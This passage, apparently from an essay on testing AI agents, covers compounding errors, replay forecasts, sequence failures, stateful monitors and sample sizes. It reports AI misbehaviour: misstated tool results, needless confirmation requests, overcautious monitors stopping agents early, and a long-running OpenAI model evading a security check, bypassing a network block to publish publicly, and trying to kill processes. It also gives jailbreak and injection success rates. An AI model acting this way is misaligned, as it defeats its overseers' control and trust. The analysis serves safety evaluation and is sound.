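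They trained models on 400 single harmful requests, each with a good and a bad reply, and the training transferred only partly to multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks fell from about 60% to 27%. After the same training, two kinds of single-message attack never succeeded against Qwen-3.5-9B, but X-Teaming, in which another language model adapts its messages to the replies, still succeeded 76.7% of the time. The attacks use different requests, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but a suite of single messages would have made this model look much safer than it was.

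### Errors measured on an expert's histories

In *imitation learning*, a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of what the expert did. It trains on situations that the expert reached, but once it acts alone, its own actions determine the situations it faces. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that its errors can then compound. If the learner errs in a share e of the expert's situations, its expected cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T² · e, where each step costs at most 1. The limit contains T² because an error can occur at any of the T steps and each error can spoil up to T steps. Ross and colleagues point out that this limit is tight, since in some problems the extra cost does grow with T².

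If e is measured in situations the learner reaches by itself, the limit is u · T · e instead, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can correct any mistake within a step or so, u is about 1 and the limit is roughly T · e.

Two hypothetical agents each run for 50 steps and err at 1% of steps when everything before was correct. One repairs every error immediately. The other never recovers, so every step after its first error is also wrong.

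| | Repairs at once | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the expert's histories | 1% | 1% |
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Expected wrong steps out of 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| Error rate on the agent's own histories | 1% | 21.8% |

Step tests give the same result for both agents on the expert's histories but different results on the agents' own histories. Multiplying the error rates from their own histories by 50 gives the expected number of wrong steps. At 100 steps, the first agent makes one wrong step on average and the second about 37.

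Occasional recovery from errors may not help much. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the expected number of wrong steps is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)]/(4e) + 1/2. For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, this gives 9.4 wrong steps. The formula matches the earlier repair calculation with r = e, where the agent gets back on track as rarely as it goes wrong.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. The learner then acts by itself, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action. These labelled situations are added to the data, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, one of the learners has an error rate on its own histories close to the lowest that any single learner could achieve on the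 collected data.

They tried this on a racing game, where a simple program steered a kart from a small image of the track. Trained only on the human expert's laps, the program kept falling off the track, and more laps did not help. The expert's laps were all very similar and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the program never fell off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the program had no data on what to do right next to one.

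A tester can make the same mistake by adding more recordings of competent staff to the refund agent's test suite. The number of tests grows, but none starts from a history in which the agent has told a customer something false. The equivalent of DAgger is to let the agent run, have a reviewer judge its steps, and turn the histories it reached into step tests. This requires running whole trajectories, which the tester hoped to avoid, but each recorded run supplies many histories the tester can reuse.

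### When length stops mattering

The T² result does not apply to every learner. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners that minimise the *logarithmic loss*, the sum of log(1/p) over all steps, where p is the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

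8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of expert runs in the training data, R is the largest total reward a run can have, |Π| is the number of policies (rules for acting) that the learner chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length T does not appear. It comes back if rewards add up from step to step, so that R grows with T, or if the learner has separate parameters for every step, so that ln|Π| grows with T. If both happen, the limit grows with T² again.

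The proof uses the second row of the table above. Until its first deviation, the learner has the same history as the expert, so the chance that it ever deviates is the same whether calculated on the expert's histories or the learner's. If a run with a deviation loses at most R, the expected loss is at most R times that chance, no matter how many later steps go wrong.

A language-model agent meets only some of the conditions.

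| Condition | Does a language-model agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training with the logarithmic loss | Yes, when it learns by predicting text; reinforcement learning has a different objective |
| The same parameters at every step | Yes |
| A fixed limit on the total cost of a run | Yes for one refund, no for a queue of parcels |
| A model able to represent what the expert does | Doubtful |
| An expert who always acts the same way | No, because people answer the same message differently |

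When the expert's choices vary, the guarantee weakens, and the shortfall shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. If rewards also add up over the run, the training data needed can grow with T² even with shared parameters. The dependence on length can also return if the model cannot fully represent the expert. Foster and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. Longer runs did not widen the gap between learner and expert when the task was to make a simulated figure walk or to play an Atari game, but they did when a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert network, which had to become more complex to handle longer series. Serval's ledger looks closer to the bracket task than to walking, because there are more codes to remember at each step.

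The theorem concerns how much training data a developer needs, so it is of little help to a tester who has only an average step error rate. Foster and colleagues note that the older limit for this case, R · T · e, is tight in general. For the agents above, if a run has a loss of 1 when anything goes wrong, the limit is 50 × 1% = 50%, while the true figure is 39.5%. Even this limit requires the agent's history to match the expert's until the first error. The refund agent's history can differ without any mistake, because a correct reply worded differently from the recording can get a different answer from the customer.

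### Hand-written, mocked and replayed histories

The easiest way to supply a history is to write one. The earlier replies in a hand-written history are usually brief and correct, so it resembles the expert's histories in the T² result. Hand-written histories suit rare cases that the tester already has in mind, such as a customer who claims to be the manager, but the tester can't learn from them how often those cases occur.

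Tests that involve tools usually rely on *mocks*, stand-ins that return prepared answers. A mocked order lookup can report a $60 kettle without a database. A tester can also mock the model. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services replace the model with scripted outputs, log everything the agent program does, and automatically compare the log with the expected behaviour. The test then gives the same result each time, and developers can use it to block the release of a faulty version. They argue that tests from the user's point of view are costly, hard to automate and poor at locating the cause of a failure.

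A test with a mocked model checks the program around the model. It can show that the harness refuses a refund before an identity check, but not what the model will request. Mocked tools tend to return clean results, whereas real services time out or return partial data. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a suite whose tools always work leaves out some of the most important histories.

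Replay gives the new system the start of a real conversation and has it write the next reply, as in OpenAI's forecasts. hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025), a guide for developers, calls this "N-1 testing" and says it often works better than having a language model play the user, though it is less flexible. The guide also suggests a quick check on whether the history matters. If a shopping bot states the wrong return policy in turn four, the developer can ask the same question in a new conversation. If the answer is still wrong, the earlier turns are probably not the cause.

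Real histories also make a test harder to recognise, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The evaluations were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. These rates measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how much its behaviour would change.

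The main weakness of replay is that the earlier turns come from a different system or person. Suppose the agent that never recovers, which has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, is tested on steps picked at random from a predecessor's recorded 50-step runs. If the predecessor was a flawless human, replay gives an error rate of 1%. If it was an older agent that also never recovered and had a 2% chance of error at each step, replay gives 37%, because many of the recorded histories already contain a mistake. In its own 50-step runs, the new agent's error rate is 21.8%. Replay can therefore underestimate or overestimate the error rate, depending on how well the predecessor did.

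Replay also stops at the new agent's reply. If the agent wrongly promises a customer $160, a grader can mark that reply as a failure, but the tester never learns whether the agent would correct itself in the next turn or pay. Recordings contain no results from tools that only the new version has. They may also contain few late turns if the old agent transferred difficult customers to staff early, while the new one keeps talking to them.

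### Forecasts from recorded conversations

In the OpenAI study forecasting how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues also measured how much these mismatches matter. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2, and then conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the test set-up were the same, so any difference in the results came from the histories. They also compared the results of the second experiment with GPT-5.4's behaviour in real use to isolate the effect of the set-up.

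The set-up caused the largest errors. Without those errors, the worst forecast among 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for GPT-5.4's use of a browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main reason was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this difference. The table gives some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

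| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

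Replay predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly, and a tester who reused the old rate would have missed it. But replay predicted that the third category would fall, when it actually rose, and that emotional dependence would fall slightly, when it more than doubled. Dependence might build up over several turns with the same model, but these figures are not enough to tell whether that or errors in the set-up made the prediction wrong.

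The choice of histories affected the forecasts. OpenAI also keeps a collection of difficult prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave. For harmful content whose rate changed by at least half between versions, replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Replay also worked, though less accurately, with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

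These results give the premise fairly good support, since histories from much older models and different users made the forecasts worse but not useless. However, the evidence comes from single replies in chat conversations, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related. The averages also pool conversations of different lengths, so a large effect confined to late turns might barely show up. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't cover sudden changes in what a model can do.

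The histories can also change while the model stays the same. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next, although updates to the standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling from the most recent conversations, though they did not do this for their own forecasts.

The agent test used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex. The new model redid the last turn, which could include many tool calls, with simulated tool results. The simulator had the original run, the matching code, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared the real run with the simulated one and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these sources, the judge mistook the simulated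 run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs this way, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. This tests the simulator but not the effect of continuing from a different model's turns, because GPT-5.4 had also written the earlier turns. Williams and colleagues also note that access to the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A new agent's behaviour is therefore hardest to simulate where it differs from the old agent's.

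Before release, a shop can test whether old recordings are a good substitute for the histories its new refund agent reaches by itself. It lets the new version handle a few hundred conversations with simulated customers, takes histories from them, and runs the same step tests from these histories and from the old recordings. If the failure rates differ, the old recordings are a poor substitute, although the result also depends on how realistic the simulated customers are. After release, conversations with real customers can replace both sets until the next version makes them out of date.

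## Failures that no single step shows

A customer tells the refund agent that her kettle arrived broken, then her toaster, her lamp, her fan and her radio. Each cost $90, which is below the $100 limit for refunds without a human, so the agent refunds all five. She receives $450 without anyone at the shop looking at her case. A tester who judged each refund separately would pass all five, and calculating the failure rate per conversation from step tests would also miss the failure.

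A *sequence failure* is a trajectory that breaks a rule even though every step looks acceptable when judged without its history. Here the rule is that no customer should receive more than $100 without a human's approval. The shop probably meant its limit to enforce this rule, but as written the limit applies to each request separately.

Unlike a bad step that the tester missed, a sequence failure can be found only with information from outside the step being graded. If the agent pays a $140 refund itself and the grader overlooks the amount, rereading that step more carefully would reveal the mistake, but rereading a $90 payment would not reveal a sequence failure. A step-level test can supply the missing information, because the grader can read the history that the test gives the model. Whether every failing trajectory contains a step that a test would fail therefore depends on how much of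 that history the grader takes into account.

### Two safe parts and an unsafe whole

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two components can reach a forbidden result together even when neither can reach it alone. In this framework, a *capability* is anything a system can do or obtain, and a rule lists capabilities that together produce another one. The *closure* of a set A of capabilities, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

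The proof is an example with three capabilities. Two of them, u₁ and u₂, are harmless, and the third, f, is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

In a shop, u₁ could be access to customer records, u₂ the ability to send e-mail to outside addresses, and f the disclosure of customer records to an outsider. An agent with only one of the two abilities is safe. Disclosure becomes possible if two agents with different abilities work together, or if one agent reads records at step three and sends an e-mail at step nine. The example needs a rule with two preconditions. If every rule had only one, anything reachable from the combined set would also be reachable from one of its parts.

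The counterexample shows that a system can be unsafe even if each part passed its own test, but it does not show how often real systems fail this way. Spera does not present the mathematics as new, and notes that security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into dangerous ones. Spera also concludes that better component design cannot repair the failure. That is true only while both abilities remain in the system, because a shop can remove the danger by denying every component access to outside e-mail.

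Other results in the paper need separate checking. One theorem implies that adding a capability to a larger set never brings more new capabilities than adding it to a smaller one. But in the example above, adding u₂ to the empty set brings one new capability, while adding it to u₁ brings two.

If someone has listed the rules, a program can check a combination by computing its closure, meaning everything that follows from it under those rules, in time proportional to the size of the list. Nobody has such a list for a language-model agent. To make one, the tester would have to write down in advance every combination of facts and actions that amounts to a leak or a fraud.

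### Rules that a checker with memory can enforce

A small addition to the step test is enough to catch the five refunds. The checker keeps a running total m of what each customer has received. When the agent requests a refund of a dollars, the checker compares m + a with $100. The first refund brings the total to $90 and passes. The second would bring it to $180, so the checker fails that step, and the customer has received $90 instead of $450.

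Alpern and Schneider worked out in *Defining Liveness* (1985) which rules allow this. They treat a rule as the set of all trajectories that obey it. The rule is a *safety property* if every trajectory that breaks it has a beginning that no continuation can repair. If σ is a trajectory that breaks the rule, and σ₁, σ₂, … are its steps, this means:

there is a step t such that every trajectory beginning with σ₁ … σₜ breaks the rule

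The shortest beginning of this kind ends with a particular step, and a grader that reads the whole history, or a sufficient summary of it, can fail the trajectory at that step. For safety properties, then, every failing trajectory contains a step that such a grader can fail.

By contrast, no single step can show that an agent has broken the rule that every customer eventually gets an answer. However many messages the agent has ignored, it could still reply to the next one. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of rule a *liveness property*. In practice, a shop can usually replace it with a deadline, such as "every customer gets an answer within three turns". That is a safety property, which a checker can test by counting turns.

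Rules differ in how much the checker has to remember.

| Rule | What the checker has to remember |
|---|---|
| No single refund above $100 | Nothing |
| No more than $100 per customer without approval | One total per customer |
| No second refund for the same item | Every item refunded so far |
| No set of disclosed facts that identifies a customer | Everything the agent has disclosed, and to whom |

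The checker sometimes needs information from outside the trajectory. If the customer makes her five requests in five conversations on different days, each conversation contains only one request and is acceptable on its own, so running whole conversations from start to finish would not reveal the problem. The checker has to get the total from the shop's payment records.

A checker also enforces only written rules, and the shop in the example had no rule about totals. Once it adds one, the step tests must include histories in which the total matters, such as one where a customer has already received $90 and asks for another $90. The four yes/no facts that defined the refund agent's 16 test states include whether the agent has already issued a refund, but not how large it was. A tester who merges histories by those facts would treat a customer who has received $5 the same as one who has received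 $95.

### Rules that compare trajectories

Suppose two customers ask for refunds on identical kettles, bought on the same day and damaged in the same way. Their messages differ only in the customers' names. Both claims are late, and the shop's policy leaves late claims to the agent's discretion. The agent pays one customer and refuses the other. It breaks no rule in either conversation, but the two outcomes together suggest that it treats customers unequally. A checker that examines each conversation separately could not detect this, even with the full transcript.

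Clarkson and Schneider named such rules in *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary property is a set of trajectories, and a single trajectory satisfies it by belonging to that set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of trajectories, and a system satisfies it if the set of all trajectories the system could produce belongs to it. The paper's examples include limits on the average response time over all runs, and secrecy rules under which an outsider's view must not depend on secret data.

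Some of these rules are still easy to test, because two finite runs are enough to show a violation. The tester can run two copies of the system side by side and check the pair as though it were one longer run. Step-level tests work well here, because the tester can keep the history fixed and change only the customer's name. With a language model, though, one payment and one refusal may be due to chance, so the rule has to compare probabilities, and the tester needs many runs of each version. A rule that the agent should approve claims equally often in two languages concerns an average over all conversations. No finite number of runs can refute it with certainty, though a large enough sample can make it very implausible.

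### Predicting violations from a summary of the history

The theory does not establish how often agents fail in this way or whether a checker with limited memory can recognise the danger in time. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to measure both in *SAFETYDRIFT*. They describe an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It searches the customer database, reads customers' e-mails, saves the data to a working file, and then e-mails the summary with raw customer data still in it. Each action is a normal part of the job, but together they leak customer data.

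They wrote 40 tasks of this sort, ten in each of four categories, and had an agent based on Claude Sonnet attempt each task several times in a simulated environment. This produced 357 trajectories of 2 to 25 steps each, 2,947 steps in total.

Their state abstraction records three things at each step:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on five levels from none to credentials
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, on four levels from read-only to network access
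- whether its actions can be undone, on three levels

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. The levels for data and tools never go down, so the state records the most dangerous level the agent has reached on each. Twelve rules sort the 60 states into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read sensitive data, used the network and taken an irreversible action is classed as violated for the rest of the run.

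Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often each risk level followed each other level in 285 training trajectories and put the frequencies into a 5 × 5 matrix P. The probability of reaching a violation within h steps from level i is the entry of P^h in row i and the "violated" column. From the mild level, 13% of steps led straight to a violation, and the probability of reaching one within five steps was 46.3%. From the critical level, the five-step probability was only 29.5%. The mild level has the higher probability because the matrix mixes different kinds of task, and mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, where violations were far more common.

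| Category | Trajectories | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

They therefore calculated a separate matrix for each category. In communication tasks, the probability of a violation within five steps was 85.1% starting from the mild level and 96.9% starting from the elevated level. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every starting level.

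The model also implies that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs without supervision. In the model, a violation is the only state an agent can never leave, so with enough steps every agent ends up there, even one that debugs code and almost never fails. Dhodapkar and Pishori advise caution about this result because real agents finish their tasks and stop, and the model has no state for a finished task.

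Treating the risk level as a state is sound only if the level has the Markov property, meaning that the next level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this by predicting the next state from the last one, two and three states, with accuracies of 75.3%, 81.6% and 83.6%. A statistical test rejected the Markov property (p < 0.001). Two runs in the same state can therefore tend to continue differently depending on how they got there, even though the state was designed to summarise the risky parts of the history. This is evidence that a few tests may not represent all the histories in a class, even when the classes are carefully designed. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the version that uses only the current state because a monitor that also used the previous state detected exactly as many violations.

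The monitor looks up the probability of a violation for the task's category and the agent's current state, and raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. It was compared with three other monitors on 72 held-out trajectories, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules about network tools and code | 44.7% | 55.9% |
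| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model shown the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Risk matrix for the task's category | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The risk matrix gave its warning 3.7 steps before the violation on average. However, the monitor also had the task's category, which almost determines the outcome. Suppose a rule flagged every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did. If the 72 test trajectories have the same proportions as the whole collection, as Dhodapkar and Pishori's way of splitting the data should ensure, this rule would detect 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as the monitor. The comparison therefore cannot show that following the sequence helped.

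The labels are also coarse. Deterministic rules assigned 85% of them from the type of tool and the sensitivity of the files, and a language model assigned the rest. The labels do not depend on what an e-mail contained. An agent that read customer records, removed every name and sent a clean summary would count as having leaked data, which may be why every communication task ended in a violation. A judge that approved such an e-mail would be right, but the comparison would score it as a missed violation. Nearly all the data come from one model. The 19 extra trajectories with Claude Haiku looked similar but were too few to confirm anything.

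### Monitors that read the conversation

A fairer test needs safe and unsafe runs that are alike in surface features such as length. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that every harmful session in an existing collection of conversations had three user turns and every harmless one had one, so a program that only counted turns separated them perfectly.

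Their own subject is *conversational risk accumulation*, the sequence failure in a conversation between a user and a model. Let g be a risk score for a single turn, and G a score that also uses the earlier turns. A session shows accumulated risk if the session as a whole breaks a policy, g never exceeds its alarm threshold, and G crosses its own threshold at some point. They list five patterns: a forbidden request split into harmless-looking pieces, pressure that gradually wears down refusals, harmless facts that together identify a person, a slow shift of the user's goal, and misleading text early in the conversation that affects later replies.

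This definition depends on the quality of g. If g scores single turns poorly, a plainly harmful message that it misses also counts as accumulated risk, so the definition does not separate sequence failures from missed bad steps. Separating them would require running a good single-turn moderation model on the conversations and showing that it finds nothing. Mishra and colleagues do not test such a model, so their results can show that the history is enough to recognise these conversations, but not that single turns are insufficient.

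The dataset contained 1,200 generated sessions of eight user turns each, covering three of the patterns, with a harmless session on a similar topic for every harmful one. A weighted sum of three warning signs (change of topic, disclosed information and weakening refusals) ranked a harmful session above a harmless one only 59.8% of the time, where guessing scores 50%. A small neural network trained on the same signs reached 99.3%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 100% when it read the full transcript.

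Part of the network's success came from recognising phrases that the generator reused. When Mishra and colleagues had a language model reword the templates, the network's score fell to 82.9%. A version trained to ignore which pattern a session followed scored 91.9% both before and after the rewording. The network did much worse when tested on a pattern left out of its training. When that pattern was facts that together identify a person, it ranked every harmful session below every harmless one. Those harmless sessions were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the many names in them triggered the warning sign for disclosed information.

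They also tested the network on 750 harmful conversations written by people and 222 ordinary chats of the same length. It ranked a harmful conversation above an ordinary one 91.9% of the time. But with the alarm threshold set on the artificial sessions, it caught only 20.7% of the harmful conversations and falsely flagged 1.8% of the ordinary ones. The harmful and ordinary conversations also came from different collections, so the network may have picked up differences between the sources. Qwen3Guard, an existing moderation model that reads the whole transcript, ranked them correctly 99.7% of the time, and another, Llama Guard 3, did so 69.5% of the time.

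### When to stop an agent

A monitor for an agent that acts has to recognise danger at the right moment. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,139 simulated trajectories and marked two turns in each, the first sign of a risk and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A well-timed stop falls between the two. In one example, the agent learns that certain files are tagged as critical, and later skips the confirmation and deletes them in bulk.

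Sixteen language models acted as monitors, reading the full history at every turn and choosing whether to let the agent continue. The best, GPT-4o, stopped the agent within the window and named the right kind of risk in 40.74% of trajectories, and the average was 28.2%. Early stops were the main problem. On average, the monitors interrupted 46.6% of trajectories before there was any sign of a risk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro interrupted 64.3%. Late stops averaged 0.4%, though the published definitions don't make clear whether a monitor that never intervened counts as late.

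These results suggest that access to the history is not enough, and that models tend to use it too cautiously. Some of the monitors seem to have reacted to single words. Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. This moved 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops into the right window, but only 27 for QwQ-32B, an open model that had stopped too early almost as often. They conclude that the closed models follow a developing risk better. The experiment also shows that particular words had caused many of Gemini's early stops.

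GPT-4o was also the main annotator of the two critical turns, which may have helped its score. Human reviewers agreed with the annotations 90.4% of the time. Every trajectory in the collection contains a hazard, so the benchmark cannot measure how often these monitors would interrupt a harmless run. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may judge the timing better.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tried to reduce both unnecessary and missing interventions by training a monitor. The monitor, a small model with 4 billion parameters, reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history and the agent's next action, and judges the action before the harness carries it out. To produce training data, a program generates a run with one unsafe action, then keeps everything before that action and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses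 to take the action, and in the other it notices the risk and completes the task another way. The three runs have the same history up to that point, so the monitor has to learn from the action itself.

On benchmarks for single actions, the monitor was right 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% for the much larger GPT-5.4. On benchmarks for complete trajectories, both scored 83.0%. Zheng and colleagues also placed the monitor in front of an agent in two simulated environments where attackers try to take control of it. The monitor reduced the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3% and lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 2.8 percentage points. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the harm score fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

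This is good evidence that a step checker with access to the history can be useful when a run contains an unsafe step, but weak evidence about runs without one, because the generator discards every plan that does not have exactly one designated unsafe action. The premise that every failing trajectory contains a failing step is true of the training data by construction. Zheng and colleagues note that they did not test longer workflows.

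### OpenAI's long-running model

The most direct report of sequence failures in real use comes from OpenAI, which in July 2026 described its staff's use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. The company's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour. In one case, the model got past a security check through a series of actions that each looked acceptable on its own. In another, it got around a block on outside access and published its results in a public code repository, although its instructions allowed it to post them only to an internal channel.

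The two cases require different checkers. Publishing the results broke an explicit instruction, so a checker that retains the instruction could mark that step as a failure, even without detecting that the model got around the block. A checker can recognise that the model evaded the security check only by working out what a series of actions is meant to achieve. It is hard to write a rule for that in advance, so the verdict depends on how well a person or another model can interpret a long record.

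OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the observed failures into new tests, and reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

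To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end, and failed only because the command timed out.

The replay is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI published no counts and did not say whether it had kept these situations separate from those it used to build the safeguards. If it had not, the replay shows mainly that the monitor detects failures its designers already knew about. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because its outputs vary and partly because OpenAI could not rebuild every environment exactly. In the several weeks after access resumed, the company saw no serious evasion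 of the safeguards, but only a limited group was using the model. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. OpenAI has not published the false-alarm rate from before or after that change.

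## What a sample of whole trajectories can establish

A shop can avoid the five premises by letting its refund agent run complete conversations and grading how each one ends. It then doesn't need to sort histories into classes or convert a rate per step into a rate per conversation, and five refunds of $90 count as a failure if the grader looks at the total. The size of the test space doesn't matter either. If 20 of 1,000 randomly sampled conversations go wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The agent's customers can have about 10^13 different conversations, but the interval would be the same with 10^130, because the calculation uses only those two counts.

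### How many clean runs a claim needs

A sample without any failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails in a share p of trajectories, the chance that n independent trajectories contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An agent with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of samples of that size.

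| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Agent time at four hours a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,200 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 hours |

The runs in the last row would take 100 agents 50 days. At just under $2 a run, the average in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 30,000 runs would cost about $60,000. Short conversations are much cheaper, but the catastrophe that Williams and colleagues describe occurs once in 10 million conversations, and ruling it out would take 30 million clean runs.

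Step tests don't need fewer steps than whole runs to support the same claim. Suppose the claim is that the parcel agent fails in at most 1% of its 1,000-step runs. With the union bound, step tests must show that at most one step in 100,000 is wrong, which takes 300,000 tests without an error. Testing the claim directly takes 300 runs without a failure, which also contain 300,000 steps. Whole runs have the advantage that the agent produces the histories itself.

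To have a fair chance of passing, the agent must also be much more reliable than the claim requires. An agent that fails on average once in 30,000 runs, a third of the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to allow for one failure should plan about 47,000 runs from the start. If the team fixes the fault instead, it has a new agent, and strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

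### When the sample differs from real use

The calculation assumes that the trajectories are independent and representative of real use, including in length, and that the shop grades them correctly.

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) note in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* that the simulated customers testers use before release tend to be too cooperative. They favour the most probable replies, so failures that follow an unusual reply rarely appear. They can also lose track of their instructions. Nakash and colleagues had a language model check the simulated customers' messages in an airline benchmark, and it judged that 28% missed the purpose of the task.

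Suppose 2% of the shop's real customers keep arguing after a refusal, and the agent gives in to one in ten of them. The real failure rate is then at least 0.2%. If no simulated customer argues, 3,000 simulated conversations without a failure would appear to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Running 30,000 without a failure would lower that apparent limit to 0.01%, but the real rate would still be at least 0.2%.

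A hostile user deliberately breaks the same assumption. Suppose again that a wording found in one of every 100,000 conversations makes the agent pay out twice. A random sample of 30,000 conversations has a 74% chance of containing no such case, and the shop can then correctly claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations fail. That claim does not cover a fraudster who knows the wording. A random sample of any size can miss a wording that is rare enough.

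Testing with hostile users doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave for ordinary users. Feng and colleagues ran four agent systems, including Codex and Claude Code, against an attacker that controlled the user's messages and could also insert commands into tool results. The attacks succeeded in 93.9% of cases on average. If the attacker had failed in all of 300 independent attempts, the 1% limit would apply only to that attacker.

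Runs can also fail together. The shop might test 30 customer stories ten times each, and if the agent misreads one story, most of those ten runs will go wrong. Let m be the number of runs in each group and ρ the correlation between two runs in the same group. The variance of the average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent runs, so n runs are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

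independent ones. For the 300 runs, a correlation of 0.5 gives 300/5.5, or about 55. A clean sample of this kind supports a limit of about 5%, instead of 1%.

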